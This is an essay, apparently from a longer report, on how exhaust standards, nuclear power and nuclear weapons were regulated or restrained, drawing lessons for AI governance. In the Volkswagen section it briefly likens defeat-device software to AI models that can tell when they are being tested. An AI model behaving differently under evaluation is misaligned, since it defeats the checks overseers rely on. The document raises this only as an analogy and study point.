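Oil refiners had to change too. They added lead to petrol to prevent engine knock, but lead coats the catalyst and stops it working. In 1974 the EPA began requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with converters, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. Lead is also poisonous, and in 1973 the EPA had issued rules to reduce it gradually in all petrol. The EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change* dates the final ban to January 1996. The amount of lead in the air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999. Because of the converter, filling stations were selling unleaded petrol two decades before the ban, though health concerns might eventually have ended leaded petrol anyway.

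New cars now emit roughly 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models, according to the EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*. More driving offset some of this gain. The agency's *Cars, Trucks, Buses, and "Nonroad" Equipment* reports that Americans drove 178% more miles in 2005 than in 1970. If cars emit 90% less per mile and people drive 2.78 times as far, total emissions fall by 72%. With a 99% cut per mile, they fall by 97%. Many buyers also switched to vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, some of which polluted three to five times as much as cars. The EPA did not hold these vehicles to the same standards as cars until it issued new rules in 1999.

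### Did the standards cause the inventions?

Converters appeared soon after the law, but engineers might have been about to develop them anyway. Lee and colleagues examined this question using 2,098 US patents on emission control that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. Patenting rose steeply in the early 1970s, began falling in the mid-1970s, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. It rose again in the 1990s, after Congress tightened the limits.

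The estimated cost of the emission equipment on a new car served as the measure of how strict the rules were. Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, even after allowing for the number of patents on cars in general. In 1978–81, just after Congress had postponed the limits, the relationship was slightly negative. Parts suppliers responded as well as carmakers, so the law created a group of companies that could profit from strict limits.

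The study has no data from before 1970 to show how much companies patented without the law. Its measure of strictness, the cost of the equipment, is also imperfect because it depends partly on what engineers have already invented. And patenting may have slumped because the hardest work was done. Lee and colleagues think the industry may have developed three-way converters by the mid-1970s, though it doubted it could perfect them in time. Even so, it would be quite a coincidence if patenting had surged around both laws for unrelated reasons.

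Fuel economy is a useful comparison because the same companies were working on the same engines under less pressure. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2011) found that the average fuel economy of new American cars improved by less than 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80%. Carmakers had used improvements in their engines to build faster and heavier cars. Knittel blames the lack of either price incentives or standards. Over about the same period, the limit on nitrogen oxides fell from 2 grams per mile to 0.07, and carmakers met it. They would probably have cut pollution far less if they had been free to choose.

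### Cleaner engines and different engines

The exhaust rules led to a much cleaner petrol engine, but not to a replacement for it. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied what makes companies work on replacements. It counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty, and followed about 3,400 patent holders from 1986 to 2005. To leave out minor inventions, it included only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

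Fuel prices differ between countries, mostly because of taxes, and each company depends on some countries more than others. Aghion and colleagues estimated how much a company depended on each country from where it had taken out patents before 1986. If a company had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, they gave American prices two-thirds of the weight in its average fuel price, before adjusting for the size of each economy.

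When a company faced 10% higher fuel prices, it filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies also tend to stay with the technology they know, as Acemoglu and colleagues' model of clean and dirty research assumes. A company with twice as many past dirty patents as another files an estimated 47% more new dirty patents but only 10% more clean ones. Having twice as many past clean patents leads to an estimated 24% more new clean ones.

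The effect of fuel prices on clean patents is less certain than the effect on dirty ones. Aghion and colleagues found that the effect on clean patents was statistically indistinguishable from zero under one of their alternative methods. Their simulation also suggests that prices have to rise a lot to overcome dirty technology's established lead. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean patents overtakes the dirty stock only well after 2030. Prices would have had to rise by 40% at the start for this to happen by 2020.

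Emission rules had no detectable effect on either kind of patent. Lee and colleagues did find an effect, but they counted patents on devices such as converters, which let a carmaker obey the rules and keep the petrol engine. Companies facing a technology-forcing standard are likely to look for the cheapest way to meet it, so lawmakers who want a different technology, rather than a safer version of the old one, need to set a limit that the old one cannot meet.

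### The test on rollers

To enforce a limit in grams per mile, regulators needed a reliable way to measure emissions. California introduced a standard driving schedule in 1961. The car's driven wheels rest on rollers that imitate the resistance of the road. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds and stops while instruments collect the exhaust. Technicians multiply the concentration of each pollutant by the volume of gas to get the pollutant's mass, then divide by the distance. On a 7.5-mile schedule, a car that just meets the carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams per mile emits 25.5 grams.

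A limit on pollution per mile holds large and small engines to the same amount. Some people wanted to limit the concentration of pollutants in the exhaust instead, but that would let a large engine that produces twice as much exhaust per mile as a small one emit twice as much pollution.

Emissions on the road vary with traffic, weather and the driver, so a company that failed a road test could blame the conditions. A test on rollers should give the company and the EPA nearly the same result for the same car. Carmakers could therefore check a prototype before building a factory line for it, and the EPA could cite evidence that was hard to dispute when it refused to approve a model. The drawback is that engineers also know exactly which conditions the car has to pass in, a problem captured in the title of Vinsel's *Designing to the Test*.

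### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen took advantage of this predictability by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the test, for example by detecting that the steering wheel was still while the wheels turned. The software ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. Johnson explains that these controls reduce performance and fuel economy, and that Volkswagen put what it believed its customers wanted ahead of the legal limits.

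Volkswagen's cars passed their official tests for years. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements made on the road with portable instruments, which showed one model emitting up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The EPA and California's regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated on the tests. The EPA's routine tests had missed the cheating, and the first evidence came from the West Virginia researchers, although SlashGear's *What Does EPA Stand For & How Did It Affect The Cars* credits the EPA's research with the discovery. The same article says the scandal affected almost 600,000 cars in the United States.

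Earlier exhaust rules had helped make this fraud possible. Carmakers put computers in cars largely to control emissions, and nobody in the 1970s foresaw how far this would go. A computer that can adjust an engine from moment to moment can also be programmed to run it differently during an inspection.

Nor was Volkswagen the only company whose cars had problems. A research paper by Srinivasan cites press reports that some Mercedes-Benz, Honda, Mazda and Mitsubishi models had failed emission tests. A car can pass on rollers and pollute heavily on the road without any illegal software, if engineers have tuned it closely to the official schedule. The European Union has since added a road test. Road tests are less repeatable, so regulators need them as a check on the laboratory figures and not as a replacement. (Evaluators of AI face a similar difficulty, since some models can tell when they are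 being tested.)

The exhaust rules were broadly successful despite the fraud. Volkswagen's diesels made up about 0.3% of the more than 210 million cars and light trucks that Americans own.

### Exhaust rules and the five questions

People could see the smog, and in the early 1950s a California researcher had traced it to traffic, but nobody knew at what level nitrogen oxides became dangerous. Heinen saw this uncertainty as a reason to stop, while Myers saw it as a reason to act. Congress sided with Myers and acted without an agreed threshold. It ignored carbon dioxide, although Myers had already mentioned the greenhouse effect in 1970. Catalytic converters don't remove carbon dioxide, and the EPA did not formally declare greenhouse gases a danger to the public until 2009.

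**Was there a substitute?** The car didn't need one, because drivers could keep the product they liked and pay somewhat more for a version with a catalytic converter, which is a safety technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense. The idea predates the act, since Heinen was already arguing against catalytic devices in 1969. As with the replacements for CFCs, companies had to turn a known principle into a cheap, durable product.

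A carmaker could have saved money by ignoring the limits, but it would have lost the right to sell new cars in the United States. The limits also applied to imports, so American firms that complied did not lose customers to dirtier foreign cars. No country stood to gain military or economic dominance by letting cars pollute more, so this is another weak test of Barnett and colleagues' prediction.

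Outsiders could measure compliance. The West Virginia researchers needed only a few cars, portable instruments and a public road, and did not need access to Volkswagen's software.

**How long did it take?** Congress passed the act almost two decades after scientists had linked cars to smog. The act gave carmakers five years to meet the first limits, but they took about eleven to meet a relaxed version. Because the limits applied only to new cars, older ones kept polluting until their owners scrapped them.

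## Nuclear power: a technology slowed in one country and built fast in another

Exhaust limits made American cars somewhat more expensive, but people kept buying them. Nuclear power stations, by contrast, became so expensive in the United States that electricity companies stopped ordering them, although no federal law banned new ones. Over the same years, France built enough reactors from an American design to supply about three-quarters of its electricity.

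A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The fuel is cheap, so the price of the electricity depends mostly on how much the plant cost to build and how long construction took.

### Two building programmes

American utilities planned about 230 reactors and cancelled more than 100, nearly half of those after construction had begun, according to POWER magazine (2018). Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but that by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants completed after 1979. These "overnight" costs are in 2010 dollars and exclude interest during construction.

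France had decided on nuclear power before the oil crisis of 1973, but the crisis made it a national priority. In 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to order 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) describes how the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in large batches and froze the design within each batch, saving engineers' new ideas for the next one. About 50 gigawatts, three-quarters of the final fleet, came into service between 1980 and 1990.

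| French series | Reactors | Megawatts each | Years of construction | Average months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 |

French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in a large American sample. But Grubler estimated from EDF's yearly spending that their cost, including interest, rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 14,500 for the N4 reactors, in 1998 francs (roughly $850 and $2,900 in 2008 dollars).

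### Why American utilities stopped ordering

American utilities had lost interest in new reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Many people blame the accident for the slowdown, but utilities placed their last order in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, found that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979.

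They put more weight on demand. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but by 1975 they had 35% more. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had put off 70 reactors by the end of September 1974.

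Interest rates made delay costly. If a utility spends evenly over T years and pays interest at rate r, the total at completion is

overnight cost × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 10% interest, a nuclear plant costs 37% more than its overnight price (the price before interest) if it takes six years to build, and 93% more if it takes twelve. American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, just as utilities with too much capacity had a reason to build slowly.

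Regulation was the other large cause. The number of federal guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out finished work. Pielke cites a finding that reactors under construction when the accident happened and completed afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. The early cancellations show that the accident was not to blame for much of the slowdown, but they don't rule out regulation, which was already tightening before 1979.

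Regulation also did not start the rise in costs. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes a government report from March 1968, before most of these rules existed, which found that costs had risen 15–20% in a single year. Wages and materials accounted for only about six percentage points of that increase.

The most detailed accounting is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which splits the cost of a standard American plant into 61 items. It attributes 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Regulation does not account for all of that 72%. In surveys from the period, building workers were idle or unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools and materials had not arrived or because crews got in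 each other's way. The paper traces the causes further for one component, the airtight containment building. Direct interference from safety inspections and checks accounted for about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017. Other safety requirements also affected its design, so 30% is closer to a minimum for the share due to safety requirements.

Weak demand probably explains most of the cancelled orders. Changing rules and badly managed construction better explain why the plants that were built cost so much. Work sometimes began with only 10% of the design complete.

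French planners misjudged demand at least as badly. In 1973 they expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF kept building anyway. It ran up debts of some 230 billion francs by the end of the 1980s, sold surplus power abroad and promoted electric heating. American utilities, by contrast, had to justify each plant to investors. Much of the difference between the two countries came from EDF's ability to keep paying for plants before they were needed.

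### Do reactors get dearer as people build more of them?

Solar panels have a learning rate of about 20%, meaning their cost falls by about 20% each time total capacity doubles. For 107 American reactors, Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate a rate of minus 115%, meaning the cost per kilowatt more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Mixing different designs might have hidden some learning, so they also looked at the four most common designs separately. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

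Construction costs also rose in France, where safety rules were stable and one company built every reactor, so the French case is harder to explain for anyone who blames American regulation. Grubler's estimates imply that French costs rose by a factor of about three and a half. In 2012, the French national auditors published construction costs for pairs of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used these data to show that Grubler's figures were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the late ones. Costs rose by 3.8% a year, not 9%, and the most expensive pair cost about twice as much per kilowatt as the cheapest.

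Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering and labour costs and cut the reported interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. These are fair complaints about the level of French costs. Including the missing money would make the rise steeper only if it went disproportionately to the later reactors. That is likely for interest, because those reactors took twice as long to build. French costs rose substantially on either set of figures, though much less than American costs.

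Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that EDF's costs fell as it built more reactors of the same type and jumped when it moved to a new type. The statistics can't prove this, because there were only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all rose together. But it fits the history. EDF kept making reactors bigger in the hope of economies of scale, and the French atomic energy agency wanted a fully French design to replace the American one. Grubler thinks these changes were the main cause of the increase in costs and safety improvements a small one, but Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety records had cost more.

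South Korea is the main counterexample. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, of which South Korea was the only one where costs fell more or less continuously. The study was by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and at the institute, which favours nuclear power. South Korea's first reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. Those begun in 1997 cost $1,690, and the latest in the study cost $1,762 to $2,061. A 40% fall over 28 reactors means costs fell by roughly 10% with each doubling of the number built, half the rate for solar panels.

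Koomey and colleagues point out that these figures come from the South Korean utility and that nobody has independently audited them, so the exact size of the fall is in doubt. South Korea still seems to have avoided the steep rise in costs seen in the United States, since most of its reactors took only 50 to 58 months to build, and construction times are easy to check. China also seems to have kept costs down. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) collects public figures showing that Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed about level, largely because Chinese factories began making parts that had been imported, some at half the price.

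Building reactors offers few chances to learn, and these are easy to waste, but experience does not itself make builders worse at their work. France's whole programme of 58 reactors amounts to fewer than six doublings of the number built. Each reactor is a huge outdoor project that a temporary workforce assembles on a new site, and every design change throws away some of what the last crew learned. South Korea and China limited this loss with a few state-backed builders, steady orders and a small number of designs. Costs can therefore stay under control, as Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues, but only under conditions that few countries have maintained for long. France lost those conditions, and Liu and colleagues note that in 2025 the auditors put the cost of recent French construction at over $10,000 per kilowatt.

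### Germany's exit and the revival

Germany explicitly decided to give up nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a gradual exit with the utilities in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It closed eight of the seventeen reactors almost at once, and the last three shut in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after 2011 cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants and imports replaced much of the lost nuclear power.

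Elsewhere governments have changed course. More than 30 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by mid-century, and the United States aims to quadruple its own. Technology companies also want nuclear power as a steady supply for data centres. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 and which its owner planned to restart. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for such closures. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for a closed reactor in Iowa, and in January 2026 Meta signed agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts, some from plants already running and some from designs not yet built commercially.

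Reopening an old reactor is easier than building a new one. The only reactors that American companies have started and finished this century, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt with interest. Pielke cites a government review that attributes the cost to incomplete engineering, late deliveries, faulty components and a workforce with no recent experience. The fourth unit cost less than the third, so the builders had learned something. But after a thirty-year break, the slowdown itself had become a cause of high costs, and it outlasted the weak demand and high interest rates that helped start it.

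The slowdown did not spread to China, which had 58 working reactors in 2024 and more than 30 under construction. Liu and colleagues expect China to overtake the United States by 2030.

### Lessons for AI

Barnett and colleagues think that people could restrain nuclear power only because coal, oil, gas and hydropower do nearly the same job. Comparing countries supports this view. France had little oil or gas of its own and built reactors, while the United States and Germany had plenty of coal and could do without them. But having substitutes explains why a country could give up nuclear power, not why it did. American utilities mostly gave up because reactors were a bad investment, which isn't deliberate restraint. Germany is a better example of restraint, and it behaved as Barnett and colleagues would predict.

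Other people see nuclear power as a warning against caution. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which also defends rapid AI development, the investor Marc Andreessen calls the failure to build nuclear plants perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The research site Our World in Data estimates that, counting accidents and air pollution, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, oil 18, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even if Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, one of the higher estimates, the nuclear figure would be around 0.6.

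A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so at these rates replacing it with coal would cause about 170 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 20. The coal figure is based on older European plants, and plants with modern filters kill fewer people. Poberejsky, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimates that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if nuclear power had displaced fossil fuels. That total is too high as a measure of the deaths caused by regulation. It starts from an American goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, which would have generated nearly twice as much electricity as the country used, and utilities would have cancelled many reactors under any rules.

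The warning's main point is still sound. Regulators counted the risks of reactors but not those of the coal plants that ran in their place. AI regulators could make the same mistake, for instance by delaying a useful medical system. But the reactor case is easier to judge, because there are decades of accident records to compare with the deaths from coal. Nobody has comparable records for the worst outcomes that people fear from advanced AI.

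Nielsen also concludes from this history that opponents can stop a technology without a law if they make it expensive enough, and thinks this plausibly happened to certain kinds of nuclear technology. Nielsen argues that public feeling can change a technology's commercial potential, so one that proves unaffordable did not necessarily lack potential from the start. The American record partly supports Nielsen's account, but bad management and high interest rates also raised costs, and opponents had little to do with either.

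Such a ban needs no treaty and no precise definition of what people may not build. But it is crude, because it works only where its supporters have influence, which in this case did not include China. It also discourages safer designs along with dangerous ones, whereas differential technology development would have aimed to get the safer designs sooner.

### Nuclear power and the five questions

People feared a rare nuclear catastrophe. Coal, the alternative, did steady harm that was hard to see because no one can name a plant's individual victims. Three Mile Island became widely known even though nobody died there.

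Nuclear power had substitutes from the start, and they were the older technology. This reverses the usual order in differential technology development. Countries that slowed nuclear power kept the more harmful product in use.

**Who gained by not complying?** France got low-carbon power and exported about 77 terawatt-hours of it a year, but it gained no decisive advantage over its neighbours. In 2007 it used slightly more oil per person than Italy, which had no reactors. A country that gave up nuclear power lost money and had dirtier air, but it could tolerate those losses.

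Governments could easily see who was building reactors, since each one takes years to build and occupies a large site. But they could not accurately measure how much a new rule improved safety. In the United States, the requirements could also change after a utility had poured the concrete, whereas a carmaker knew its emissions limit in grams per mile before it designed an engine.

**How long did it take?** American reactor orders stopped within about five years of the first oil shock, and the industry has not recovered after almost fifty years. Germany took 23 years to get from its first phase-out agreement to its last reactor closure. Worldwide, the number of working reactors grew only from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

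## Nuclear weapons: limits on a technology with no substitute

A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, but no other weapon comes close to a nuclear bomb, which can destroy a city by itself. Barnett and colleagues therefore regard nuclear weapons as the true test of whether people can control technology. They think governments failed that test, because many countries built and stockpiled the bomb despite international efforts to stop them.

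Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts their combined stock at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Governments failed if they aimed to keep every country from having the bomb, but they did much better if they aimed to keep most countries from having it.

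### The Baruch Plan

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, who had already imagined a nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues to keep their results from the Nazis, but a French team published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Katja Grace concludes that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best. During the war, the United States tried to keep the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, secret. Soviet spies got inside it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that an AI company could not count on a long lead over its rivals in which to work on safety.

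For a few years after the Second World War, governments seriously discussed giving up the bomb. In March 1946, a group of American officials and advisers proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They doubted that inspectors could police plants run by individual countries, because the same material can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Under their proposal, a country running such a plant would be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for.

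The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first.

Each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The talks failed, and both countries continued their nuclear weapons programs.

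Of the researchers Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. For the same reason, they expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and had little reason to trust foreign inspectors.

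### A ban on tests in the open air

The next attempt was much less ambitious. By the early 1960s, American and Soviet tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and some was turning up in milk and children's teeth. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they could not agree on how to check for them. Countries could detect an explosion in the open air from far away, but with the instruments of the time they could mistake a small underground blast for an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

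The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did little to slow the development of weapons. The two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, because testing underground was a good substitute for testing in the open air.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

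The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, is a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets out the promises, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the same division of labour for AI.

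Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain was possible, unlike the Baruch Plan, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. The superpowers were asking other countries, not each other, to give something up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an article in Asterisk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which all had nuclear weapons programmes at some point, stayed out for at least two decades. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

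Inspectors check nuclear material much as an accountant checks a warehouse. For each site and period, they calculate

missing material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The country keeps the records, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count the bundles of fuel. Checking the records is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, because nobody can measure liquids and scrap exactly.

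Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the diversion must be at least 3.3 standard errors, or about 260 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so a country could take enough for thirty bombs before inspectors could reliably detect it from the annual accounts. Inspectors at large plants therefore draw up accounts more often, and also use cameras and seals. Few countries have such plants.

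### Secret programmes and North Korea

Inspectors can't find a secret plant by checking accounts of declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust for traces of undeclared work.

Civilian technology also helped some countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a company in the Netherlands. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

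In 1992, inspectors in North Korea took samples showing that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed after 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning, but they were unwilling to risk a war that could have destroyed much of Seoul, and sanctions were not enough to stop the program.

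Iran has been a different kind of failure. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have had no access to the most important ones since then. Iranian sites were hit again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the first attack began. Iran could make about ten bombs from that amount if it enriched the uranium further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much is left or where it is. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,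 its report says* (2026). The bombing badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but other governments lost most of their knowledge of the material Iran already had.

### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were about six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and seven in 1975, if India's first device counts. Only two more countries have since built nuclear weapons and kept them.

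The gap between the fifteen or twenty nuclear powers Kennedy forecast and the actual seven does not measure what policy achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he had a reason to stress the danger, and his forecast applied only "unless we are successful". Forecasts from this period also relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, and many of those countries might never have wanted one.

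A better starting point is the number of countries that showed some interest in nuclear weapons. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and notes that they abandoned most of them. If each programme belonged to a different country, and nine countries have the bomb today, governments gave up 22 to 29 programmes, or roughly three-quarters. That share depends on how seriously a government had to consider the idea to be counted. A country that commissioned a study and lost interest showed less restraint than South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

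### Why countries stopped

Scholars disagree about why so many countries stopped. The reasons seem to have varied, and most countries had several at once.

| Country | When it stopped | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1960s | Cost, public opposition, hope of American help in a war |
| South Korea | 1970s | American threats to end support |
| Taiwan | 1970s and 1988 | American pressure |
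| Argentina and Brazil | Around 1990 | Civilian governments, less rivalry, mutual inspections |
| South Africa | 1989–1991 | End of regional wars, coming change of government, wish to end its isolation |
| Libya | 2003 | Sanctions, talks with Britain and the United States, little technical progress |

The strongest evidence that policy mattered comes from South Korea and Taiwan. Both had capable engineers and feared a hostile neighbour, but they stopped pursuing nuclear weapons after the United States, on which they depended, demanded it. According to Asterisk, India's nuclear test prompted the superpowers to press their allies more generally. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in eastern Europe.

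An ally's promise of defence is a partial substitute for a country's own bomb. Barnett and colleagues could say that this explains the restraint, since they expect people to give up technologies that have substitutes. But it also makes nuclear weapons a less pure test than they suggest. Alliances don't explain every decision either, since Britain and France built bombs although the United States had promised to defend them, and Sweden gave up its programme without any formal guarantee.

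States can also break the promises they make in return for disarmament. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but other governments have surely noticed what happened.

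The scarcity of bomb material made all the other methods easier. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Uranium ore is fairly common, but bomb-ready uranium and plutonium are scarce. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, so a country has to process about six tonnes of natural uranium to get the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. Producing bomb-ready uranium and plutonium took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget.

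Designing a bomb is easier than making the material for it. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked a few young physicists to design one without access to secret designs, and they produced a credible design in about three years. If knowledge had been the main obstacle, the bomb would probably have spread much further. Exporters could concentrate on controlling equipment and material rather than knowledge. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections.

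Norms are the hardest cause to test. *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) argues that norms can slow the spread of weapons once institutions support them. By the 1990s a country that built a bomb was breaking a promise that nearly every other country had made, and this probably strengthened opponents of the bomb inside governments. But countries that want to be respectable usually also want trade and allies, so it is difficult to isolate the norm's effect.

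### Weapons that nobody built

Steering also affected which weapons the nuclear powers built. Maas lists many that they considered and dropped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for contaminating land. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage.

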